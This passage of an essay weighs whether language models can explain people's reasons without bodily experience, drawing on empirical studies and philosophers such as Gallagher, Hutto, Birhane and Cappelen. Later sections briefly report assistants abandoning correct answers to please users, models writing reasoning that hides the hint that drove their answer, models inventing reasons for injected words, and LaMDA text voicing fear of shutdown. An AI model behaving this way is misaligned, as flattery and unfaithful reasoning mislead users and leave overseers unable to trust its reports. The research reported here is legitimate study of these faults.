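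Over 100 rounds, Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time but had an average regret of 0.971. If it had played the winning response to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Mixtral, the best of the language models in this first experiment, predicted about as well but had a regret of 0.542.

Gallagher could say that these models were onlookers even while playing, because what they knew about the other player had so little effect on their moves. By 2 or 3 months, babies adjust to how a partner responds. But the models had nothing to see or hear in this game, because they received each move as text. Riemer and colleagues also tested a simple program that kept a table of what had happened after each move and used it to choose the next one. It had a regret of 0.083, far better than any of the language models, although it was no more embodied than they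 were.

The language models in that experiment date from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examines open models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families playing three games with hidden information. The researchers decoded the models' internal estimates of the game and found that these were only weakly linked to what had happened and to what the models did. Over repeated rounds, the estimates drifted further from what the evidence supported. Seeing an opponent might give a player more evidence, but these models did not make good use of the evidence they already had.

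The gap between predicting and adapting may be larger when models have to work together. *ToMAS* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models can report a partner's beliefs but score 0% on the hardest tests of using those beliefs to coordinate in a simulated setting. The models have to plan and remember as well as understand their partners, so it is hard to say which weakness causes the failures. Newer models have not clearly closed the gap, but most of the evidence so far points to poor reasoning and planning as the cause.

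### What words convey about the senses

If text leaves something out, the gap should show in how models treat words for things that people see, touch and do. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that people had rated in two large surveys. One survey covered seven features that don't directly involve a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. In the other, people rated how much they experienced something through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and how much they used each of five parts of the body. For "flower", they might have rated how much they experienced it by smell or by moving their legs.

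Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models and had each one rate the words four times. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. People don't agree perfectly about how exciting a flower is, for example, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other.

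In 16 of 28 comparisons on features that didn't involve a particular sense, there was no evidence that the models fell short of human agreement. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for the parts of the body. All six of these sensory and motor results came from GPT-4, and none came from the two models trained only on text.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compares ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people's average ratings. On whether something is good or bad, both models' ratings had correlations above 0.90 with people's. On how much people experience something by sight, the correlation was only 0.27 for GPT-3.5 but 0.76 for GPT-4. On how much they use their feet and legs, it was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

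Images may explain the improvement. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features more closely connected with vision, and this connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini compared with PaLM, the figure was 26%. But the models also differed in other ways, which their developers have not fully disclosed, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of images.

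In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which can process images as well as text. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's ratings, lower than for any other sense or part of the body. So a model that can process images doesn't necessarily give human-like answers about seeing.

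They then trained the model further on people's ratings. For English words, the similarity between the model's and people's arrangements of the words by sensory and motor features rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its answers about English words, and even its answers about movement, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. The model had gained no new senses, so some of the apparent effect of lacking a body must have had another cause, such as using the rating scale differently from people.

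The model learned from the ratings of people who had smelled flowers and moved their legs, much as we learn about quarks from physicists. It may also have learned something narrow, since its ratings barely improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory questions in a different format. Further training can reduce the gap, but all the models in these studies are at least two years old, and how much of the gap remains in current models is uncertain.

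The features that text conveys well are probably the more important ones for understanding reasons. To follow the story of the clock, you need to know that people value heirlooms and are hurt by quarrels, but you hardly need to know how much they use their arms to pick up a clock. However, both text-only models did much worse than people at judging how much a word involves sensations inside the body, and these sensations may matter for understanding what it is like to be afraid or ashamed. The ratings also concern people's own senses and movements, so they don't test whether a model can recognise what someone else is feeling, which is the main subject of Gallagher's theory.

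### Seeing people interact

In 2025, Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues reported a test of more than 350 image, video and language models. They used three-second videos of people in everyday situations and measured how well each model's internal activity predicted people's ratings of the videos and viewers' brain responses. Many of the vision models did well on features of the scene, such as how large the space was, but poorly on what the people were doing and whether they were interacting.

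The researchers also gave language models written descriptions of the videos. These models predicted people's ratings of actions and social interactions better than the models that had processed the videos themselves. This fits the narrative-only hypothesis, because the language models only had to process text written by people who had already watched the videos. But the language models were poor at predicting activity in a part of the brain that may specialise in processing the sight of people moving and interacting, so the descriptions apparently left out something that viewers' brains responded to.

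Many of the vision models in that study were built to classify images or actions, not to answer questions about people. Severi Santavirta and colleagues got better results from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They asked it to rate 138 social features, such as whether someone was laughing or seemed dominant, in images and clips from films. Its ratings were close to human viewers' average ratings. So a general-purpose model can identify much of what people see in a social scene, at least when actors display emotions clearly.

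Understanding a longer exchange seems to be harder. In SoMi-ToM, a benchmark from 2025, people and vision-language models answer multiple-choice questions about characters working together in a simulated world. The models scored on average 40.1 percentage points below people when they had only what one character could see and hear at the time, and 26.4 points below when they had a full video and a written record of what had happened. They may have missed things in the images, but they also had to keep track of goals and events, as in You and colleagues' stories. A better test would give the models an accurate written description of everything in the images. If they then did as well as people, we would know that seeing was the problem.

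In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models on two tasks from psychology. In the Director Task, you look at shelves holding several objects while a "director" on the other side asks you to move one. Some of the shelves have backs, so the director can't see what is on them. If she asks for the small candle and the smallest one is hidden from her, she must mean a different candle. When the models answered without reasoning first, they chose the object that only they could see on 78% of trials. Children often make this mistake, and adults sometimes do.

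Several models did much better when they could reason before answering. The picture hadn't changed, so they must have been able to process the image of the shelves well enough. Their earlier mistakes look more like those on the story about the mouldy crisps, where models could identify what someone was unaware of but didn't use that information.

The other task used animations of moving triangles, which Uta Frith, Francesca Happé and colleagues developed for research on autism. In one kind, the triangles drift at random. In a second, they do something simple, such as one chasing the other. In a third, one triangle seems to coax or trick the other, and most people describe what it wants or thinks. The models' descriptions of the first two kinds were similar to those of typical adults. But the models attributed too little intention to the triangles in the third kind, and their scores were closer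 to the average for autistic adults than for non-autistic adults.

That comparison gives little evidence about what caused the scores. Vision-language models commonly process a video as a series of still frames, and may miss the small hesitations that make a triangle look reluctant. People see these hesitations as the animation plays. If this explains the models' failure, they failed to perceive the kind of movement in which Gallagher thinks we see intentions. But the models could instead have detected the movement and described it literally. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by giving the models a precise written account of how the triangles moved.

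None of the nine models was closest to typical adults on both tasks. The model that was most like adults on the shelf task attributed too little intention to the triangles, while the best model on the triangle task made the childish mistake with the shelves. So newer models have not reliably closed the gap in perception, though reasoning helps several of them take another person's viewpoint. Gallagher treats the abilities of the embodied base as closely connected in people, but in these models they seem to be separate.

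### Timing a response

A model that watches a video does not take part in what it sees. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of tests for robots and other AI systems that act in the world, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for using fixed text, and add that even tests with images and video rarely require a model to interact while it reasons. Live conversation with a voice model is a partial exception, because the model has to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

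In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues studied questions and answers in ten languages and found that the average gap before a reply was about a fifth of a second. Preparing even a single word takes longer than that, so a listener has to start planning her reply before the speaker has finished. She also says things like "mm" and "right" while the speaker is talking, to show that she is listening without taking over.

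In a 2025 study, Siddhant Arora and colleagues had people talk with several voice systems. The systems sometimes failed to speak when they should have, sometimes interrupted too aggressively, and rarely gave the small signals people give while listening. Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues introduced Full-Duplex-Bench that year, which tests whether a system waits when a user pauses, signals that it is listening, replies promptly and handles interruptions. Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, often started talking when the user had only paused, while Google's Gemini Live was better at waiting.

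The narrative-only hypothesis predicts these failures, because a written conversation contains very little about timing. But some of them result from how engineers build the systems. In many systems, a separate component waits for a long enough silence and then sends the user's words to a language model as text. The language model never receives the pauses or the rise and fall of the voice, so we can't judge from the system's bad timing how well the model could have used them. The tests date from 2025, so they don't measure how far the voice models of 2026 have improved. Timing could be one of the easier gaps to close, since models can learn from plenty of recordings of people talking.

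Better timing would not necessarily mean that a model had primary intersubjectivity, since a program that said "mm" at every short pause might be quite convincing for a while. Researchers could investigate further by adapting Murray and Trevarthen's experiment. Partway through a conversation, they could replace the user with a recording of her from a few minutes earlier. She would sound just as lively but would no longer be responding to the model. A baby of 2 or 3 months would probably notice. If a model carried on as before, it would be responding to the sound of a person without detecting whether she was responding to it.

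Roboticists have come closer to the earliest exchanges between babies and adults. Sofiane Boucenna, Philippe Gaussier and colleagues built a robot head that made facial expressions while a person opposite copied them. The robot linked what it saw with the expression it was making, and after a few minutes it could recognise and imitate the person's expressions without having been given any labelled faces. In 2015, Paul Ruvolo, Daniel Messinger and Javier Movellan reported that babies up to about 4 months old timed their smiles so that their mothers smiled as much as possible while the babies smiled relatively little. When the researchers programmed a childlike robot to time its smiles in the same way, it had a similar effect on students. The first robot learned something about faces from being imitated, which a model trained on text can't do. The second kept an exchange going without learning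 anything about the person opposite, so a machine can play the baby's part without understanding its partner. Neither robot learned from stories, and until one does, we can't tell whether this kind of start would help a machine to explain people's reasons.

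## Arguments over whether reasons can be explained without the base

An engineer who wants to build a sociable robot needs some account of how people understand one another, such as theory theory or simulation theory. In *Social cognition and social robots*, Gallagher (2007) argued that neither theory, nor a combination of the two, describes what people do when they meet, and he offered his own account as an alternative. He thought it more important to ask whether the theories were accurate than how robots based on them would differ. By 2013 he was arguing that engineers would have to build on enactive principles whichever theory they preferred, because a robot that works among people has to make sense of them by acting and responding.

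Gallagher also noted that people bring a great deal of background know-how to their encounters, and that they get it from stories as well as bodily skills. A model trained on text has a vast number of stories but no bodily skills. Gallagher, however, was writing about machines that share a room with people. A machine could be unable to hand someone a cup of tea and still explain why she wanted one. His joint account with Hutto, published in 2008, was written with children in mind, so its implications for language models depend on how far its premises apply beyond them.

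### From how children learn to what anything needs

The quickest route from the theory to a verdict on machines is this argument:

1. Children acquire the ability to explain actions by reasons through the embodied base.
2. Human beings could not acquire it in any other way.
3. If human beings can acquire an ability only through something, that thing is essential to the ability itself.
4. Nothing can have an ability without what is essential to it.
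5. Therefore, nothing can explain actions by reasons without the embodied base.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 4 is true more or less by definition. Premise 1 is Gallagher and Hutto's developmental claim. Premise 2 goes further than they do. Hutto says only that people's skills in folk psychology are "normally acquired" through stories and the support of others, and he allows that this may be true only in certain cultures. Deaf and blind people show that a child can manage without a particular sense, but nobody knows whether she could do without any responsive contact.

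Even if premise 2 is true, premise 3 needs more than a developmental claim, and research on children could not establish it. Perhaps nobody can learn long multiplication without first learning to count things, but a pocket calculator gives the right answers without ever having counted anything. You might object that the calculator doesn't really multiply, and only displays digits that people read as a product. That may be right, but it is a claim about what multiplication is, which can't be established by watching children learn their tables.

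Premise 3 requires constitutive or semantic dependence that no creature could bypass. Enabling dependence would not be enough, since it might only reflect how human beings are built. Philosophers writing about language models have argued both for and against the stronger kind of dependence.

### Language as taking part

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, defend something close to premise 3. They work in the enactive tradition, whose members see language as something people do together and prefer the verb "languaging". In their view, anyone who credits models with language assumes that a language is a complete thing that enough data can capture. They compare language to a river, since water taken out of a river is no longer the river, however much you take.

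Birhane and McGann argue that language models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness. A speaker has a body, so when she can't find the words, she can draw on experiences she shares with the listener. She also takes part in the conversation, which means constantly repairing it. Birhane and McGann cite a finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds. A speaker also has something to lose. On platforms where software hides posts that mention death, users write "unalive" for "dead" because they badly want to keep talking about it. A model could make the same substitution if prompted, but it has no need to keep the conversation going.

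On this view, explaining your reasons is something you do with another person. When the woman tells her sister why she took the clock, she is trying to repair their relationship and may make it worse. A model that produced the same sentences would have no relationship to repair. Birhane and McGann call everything such models write "fabrication", even when it is true, because the same process produces both true and false statements. They compare a true answer to a video-game landscape that happens to resemble a real place. So a model would lack even the narrative layer. In their view, playing with a baby who cannot yet talk is closer to a minimal case of language than producing a grammatical sentence.

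This is a good argument about conversation, but it applies less well to the explanation itself. Suppose the sister gives a model the will, the neighbour's remark and the fact that the clock is missing. The model generates a possible explanation, which hadn't occurred to the sister, that the woman thought the clock was for sale. The sister has now learned why the clock went, whether or not she and the model were languaging. Birhane and McGann could say that all the understanding was hers, and in one sense it was, but someone or something else connected the neighbour's remark with the missing clock.

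Other philosophers who start from embodied theories of mind reach a milder conclusion. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, agree that a language model is not an autonomous agent, because it doesn't produce or maintain itself, set its own goals, or act as the full source of its exchanges with people. But they think it can carry out tasks that have a purpose built into them, and they call it an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. They also warn that people who dismiss these systems as simple statistics tend to overlook what they can do. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and calls models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making through dialogue instead of through a body. That doesn't seem to adequately answer Birhane and McGann, who think a reply counts as taking part only if it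 matters to whoever makes it.

Some of their evidence is also out of date. They use a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 to illustrate how models lose track of what is being discussed, and they ask how often a model has requested clarification. Some products now do this routinely before starting a long task. Developers can train a model to ask questions, so the lasting part of the argument is about stakes. It gives a reason to deny that a model explains itself to anyone in the way a person does, but not much reason to deny that a model can work out why a person acted.

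### Patterns left by embodied speakers

The philosophers Christoph Durt and Thomas Fuchs wrote *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* with Tom Froese, whose team ran the cooperative version of the virtual-line experiment. They think the success of language models is puzzling for anyone who sharply separates the form of language from its meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. Durt, Froese and Fuchs ask how such a system could then rearrange old forms into text with new and relevant meaning.

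Their answer is that people's use of language leaves patterns in what they write. They compare language to a glove shaped by many hands. The glove guides each speaker's movements, and those movements gradually reshape it. A language model moves the glove electronically, with no hand inside, but the fingers still bend in the usual places because hands put the creases there.

Durt and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 answers a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. The answer describes growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, and it is easy to sympathise with. No one had to be anxious for GPT-3 to generate it, because anxious people had already written many similar sentences. In the same way, a model can explain why a woman took a clock because people have written so much about quarrels, heirlooms and things they feared losing.

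If Durt and colleagues are right, semantic dependence would require only that someone with a body gave the words their use, and that person need not be the explainer. Without the base, there would be no reason-explanations to learn from, but a model that lacks the base could still produce intelligible ones. The conclusion of the numbered argument would then be false as it stands, although everything the model could do would depend on creatures that have the base. Durt and colleagues would not say that the model understands its explanations, however. They think that readers supply much of the sense, as with any text, and that the output will be full of clichés. For example, when Google's model LaMDA produced text confessing a deep fear of being switched off, it was repeating a theme familiar from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

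A generous reader can make a vague explanation seem profound, but generosity doesn't affect whether a prediction is correct, such as a model's prediction that the woman would give the clock back on learning about the insurance. The models' successes on unfamiliar stories therefore have to be explained by what the models do, even if that turns out to be a very elaborate use of patterns.

An experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests what that might involve. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to keep track of the board, although it never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers showed this by training separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or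 empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, the researchers left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the model handled those games just as well.

A model might similarly learn to track what a character believes, because that helps to predict the next sentence. But the analogy is limited, because the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the position on the board, while nothing anyone writes about a family quarrel completely determines what the sisters think of each other. Later researchers have also suggested that the Othello model relies on thousands of small rules instead of a few general principles. Durt and colleagues could accept all of this, since they already allow that models capture some aspects of meaning in a limited and distorted way. They would still have to defend the claim that this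 is something less than a skill. Hutto's account makes that claim harder to defend, because he thinks children also learn to explain reasons by picking up a pattern from examples.

### Narrative competence alone

A third position holds that a model can have narrative competence without the embodied base. This reading fits Gallagher and Hutto's account, which treats the two as separate achievements. Hutto also rejects the idea that evolution gave our ancestors a mental device for explaining actions, because guesses about other people's reasons are often wrong and the device would have predicted behavior poorly. He thinks people pass the skill on through stories from one generation to the next. If so, a machine with no evolutionary history isn't missing an inherited device, and it has the stories. Test results roughly fit this position, since models are better at explaining what people do than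 at timing a reply or interpreting a subtle movement.

In Hutto's account, a child already has a basic practical grasp of belief and desire when she starts learning from stories. She knows what it is to want a biscuit before she hears that Red Riding Hood wants to visit her grandmother. A language model has no such grasp before its first story, so if it has these concepts at all, it must have learned both the concepts and how they fit together from the same text.

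A language model could more plausibly learn what "believe" means from text alone than what "want" means. Gallagher and Hutto think children come to understand belief through conversations in which people disagree, and a model's training data include many disagreements, found in court judgments, angry letters and people correcting each other's memories of a film. Although the model takes no part in these disagreements, the records contain a good deal of information about how beliefs differ from facts. Written records cannot, however, give a model an experience of wanting something.

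Hutto's view that basic minds lack content removes one reason for thinking that a model's use of language must rest on a mind like a baby's. But he also thinks that people come to have thoughts with content by joining in public practices, whereas a model learns from the records of those practices. The narrative practice hypothesis does not settle whether learning from the records is enough, because children always take part in the practices as well.

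### Belief and meaning without a body

Cappelen and Dever take the most generous position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that ChatGPT appears to understand questions and answer them. For example, it says Paris when asked for the capital of France. They argue that whoever reliably answers questions about a subject knows something about it, and whoever knows something believes it. They add that answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that models have beliefs, desires and plans, a position they call going the whole hog.

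Cappelen and Dever present these steps as evidence, not as a definition of the mind. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he might be innocent. Similarly, they say, being able to imagine a system that talks as we do and understands nothing doesn't show that ChatGPT is such a system. To show that, a philosopher would have to identify something that we have and ChatGPT lacks, and explain why it matters.

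A body is an obvious candidate. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued that nothing can count as having beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply that many people revise their beliefs badly but still have them. They also test ChatGPT by telling it that a bag contains 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that the user has drawn a marble. ChatGPT is 99.9% confident that the marble is red, but lowers the figure to zero when told that it is small. ChatGPT has only the user's word for this, but people also learn most of what they know about Mongolia from others. Cappelen and Dever argue that the model is in contact with the world through our writing, as we are through our sense organs.

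The difference is larger than the comparison with sense organs suggests. Models run on physical computers, but *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) describes them as disembodied because they do not interact continuously with a lasting world, from one place in it, alongside others who are doing the same. The onlooker could see the woman at the door reach for her keys because they were both in such a world. It is less obvious that you have to be in one to infer, from a description, what she believed about the clock.

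Shevlin's (2026) *Three frameworks for AI mentality* helps limit the claim by distinguishing "deep" mental concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, from "shallow" ones, which depend much less on it. Shevlin counts belief and desire, the two ingredients of a basic reason-explanation, as shallow. If he is right, a creature could have both without being built like us. Grief might still be a deep concept. If so, a model that explained the woman's visit by her grief for her father would be using a word for a state it could not be in.

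Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever, and only partly share their position. They begin with existing theories of what it takes for something to represent the world, and argue that models meet the main conditions. One objection is that a text-only model has never been in contact with a cat. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that representation doesn't always need direct contact. A barometer represents a coming storm, though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A model also doesn't need to see colours to learn how they are related. When researchers gave GPT-3 examples of numerical codes for shades of red, it could use them to work out codes for blues.

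Goldstein and Levinstein think belief and desire require stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive. A coding agent that makes a plan, runs tests and tries again when they fail seems to want the program to work. But its goal comes from the user, it may remember nothing the next day, and its behaviour reflects a mix of training and instructions. So they reject the requirement of sensory contact without concluding that models want anything.

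The weakest point in the whole-hog argument is the observation it begins with. Durt and colleagues note that people attribute intentions even to geometric shapes moving on a screen, and that anyone who understands a text tends to imagine an author who meant it. This makes the observation poor evidence, not just possibly mistaken, because people would tend to see intentions whether or not they were there. Similarly, if you found Jones with a knife and then noticed film cameras, he might still be a murderer, but the knife would no longer be good evidence of it.

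This is awkward for Gallagher, who also tells us to trust what we seem to perceive in other people. He could answer that we learned to see anger by being with people who are sometimes angry, not by dealing with machines. That is a sensible reason to trust our perception less with a chatbot, but it does not show that the chatbot understands nothing.

A language model might explain other people's reasons without having any of its own. How plausible that is depends on which theory of mindreading you accept. According to theory theory, explaining someone's reasons requires general knowledge about minds, and text contains a great deal of that. According to simulation theory, it requires beliefs and desires of one's own, or something like them, with which to simulate the other person's. So theory theory, the view Gallagher has spent the most effort attacking, makes it most plausible that a model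 trained only on text could explain people's reasons.

### A character in a story

The case for doing without the base is easiest to make when explaining a fictional character's reasons. Everything anyone can know about Red Riding Hood's reasons is in the story or follows from it. Readers cannot study her face, and she cannot tell them that they have misunderstood her. A human reader also has nothing at stake in the explanation, so the argument from precariousness is weak here.

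Bodily abilities may still affect how people read. Birhane and McGann draw on the literary scholars Marco Caracciolo and Karin Kukkonen, who argue that readers rely on shared attention, emotional resonance and a feeling for rhythm. They had mainly long narratives in mind. You might feel a chill when the woman puts down her keys, and the chill might make you notice that she isn't coming back. But someone who felt nothing could reach the same conclusion by asking why a person would leave behind their only way back in. Unless explaining the act partly consists in having the feeling, the feeling is one way to reach the explanation.

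Models make mistakes about stories, but hints and better ways of tracking events often correct them. None of the evidence so far supports premise 3 for this use.

### A person who can correct the account

Hutto considers conversation with the person who acted to be the main setting for explaining actions by reasons. A model is at more of a disadvantage there, though part of that disadvantage has nothing to do with bodies.

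Suppose the woman tells a chatbot what she did, and it suggests that she left the keys because she was angry. She replies that she wasn't angry, and wanted her sister to know that she had given up on the house. The chatbot can then revise its account, much as ChatGPT does in Cappelen and Dever's example when a user points out that it has credited a book to the wrong philosopher. But the woman had to notice the mistake and put it into words. A friend across the table might have seen her wince at the word "angry" and asked what was wrong with it.

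Timing also matters in conversation. Shanahan points out that a computer can pause for any length of time between two words of a model's answer without changing what comes next. But if the woman's sister paused for ten seconds after hearing about the clock, the woman would probably start explaining again. Text-trained models miss such cues, but so do people who write to each other, and they still manage to explain themselves, though more slowly and with more misunderstandings.

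Another weakness is that chatbots accept correction too easily. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that several AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. This is a serious fault when a chatbot is helping people understand their reasons, because people deceive themselves. If the woman says that she never cared about the money, a good listener might remind her that she mentioned the clock's value three times. The fault probably comes more from training that rewards answers people like than from the lack of a body. Even without being able to see anyone wince, a model trained to disagree when the evidence warrants it would be a better partner in this kind of conversation.

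Face-to-face conversation may still depend on the base in a way that letters don't, but premise 3 is true only if every way of explaining reasons depends on it.

### One's own act

We usually assume that people explaining their own actions know something an onlooker doesn't. Researchers can sometimes check a language model's explanation of its answer against the computation that produced it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total, while another determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school of adding the ones, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

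The model had apparently learned to add one way and describe addition another way, and its description was the method people usually write down. This looks like narrative competence without access to what the narrative is supposed to be about. But the model was asked how it added, not why it did something, and people are also bad at explaining how they do things, such as recognising an aunt in a crowd.

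Another Anthropic study from 2025 comes closer to the question of reasons. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, the models gave reasons that left out the hint that had changed their answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

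People also sometimes give explanations that don't match how they made a choice. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Asked why, they praised the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Position was a cause of the choice but not anyone's reason for it, so a shopper who said that the pair felt softer may have been sincere. A 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues found a case that is harder to excuse. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for an explanation. Most of the swaps went unnoticed, and some people justified their choice by features that only the rejected face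 had.

Birhane and McGann mention this research, but they refuse to call what models do confabulation. They regard human confabulation as an invented story that keeps a conversation going, and think a model only generates plausible text. They also hold that a model's true statements are fabrications because they come from the same process as its false ones. By that reasoning, many of people's true explanations of their own behaviour are fabrications too. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who merely heard about an experiment often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would do such a thing, and are right when those ideas happen to fit.

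The narrative practice hypothesis would also lead us to expect roughly this. Someone who has learned from stories what counts as a good reason for buying stockings will tend to attribute that reason to herself. Having bodies and a lifetime of dealing with others did not help the shoppers explain their choices accurately. Gallagher may be right that self-narratives draw on rich knowledge of our bodily and emotional lives, but that knowledge does not guarantee their accuracy.

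More recent studies suggest that models sometimes rely on slightly more than common ideas. Later in 2025, Lindsey identified patterns of activity that corresponded to particular concepts, inserted them into Claude models, and asked whether the models noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions. In another test, he put an irrelevant word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason.

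The model apparently used some trace of its earlier activity as well as rereading its words, and the researcher could forge that trace. The model disowned the word until he did so. This does not show that it did better than the people with the swapped photographs, because an absurd word is much easier to disown than one face out of two. Lindsey worked for the company that makes the model, and he stressed that the ability was unreliable.

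Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, also in 2025, tested something more like a reason for acting. They trained GPT-4o on examples of choices, such as which flat to buy, that gave particular weight to features like natural light and quiet but never stated those weights. The model could then report with some accuracy how much each feature counted in its choices. Training it to make these reports improved their accuracy, even for choices not covered in that training. It could have worked out the weights as an onlooker might, by considering what it would choose in various cases.

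A fairer test, suggested by the onlookers in Nisbett and Wilson's research, is whether an explainer does better than an outsider with the same information. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tried this by training one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions and training a second on the record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own responses better than the second did, but its advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.
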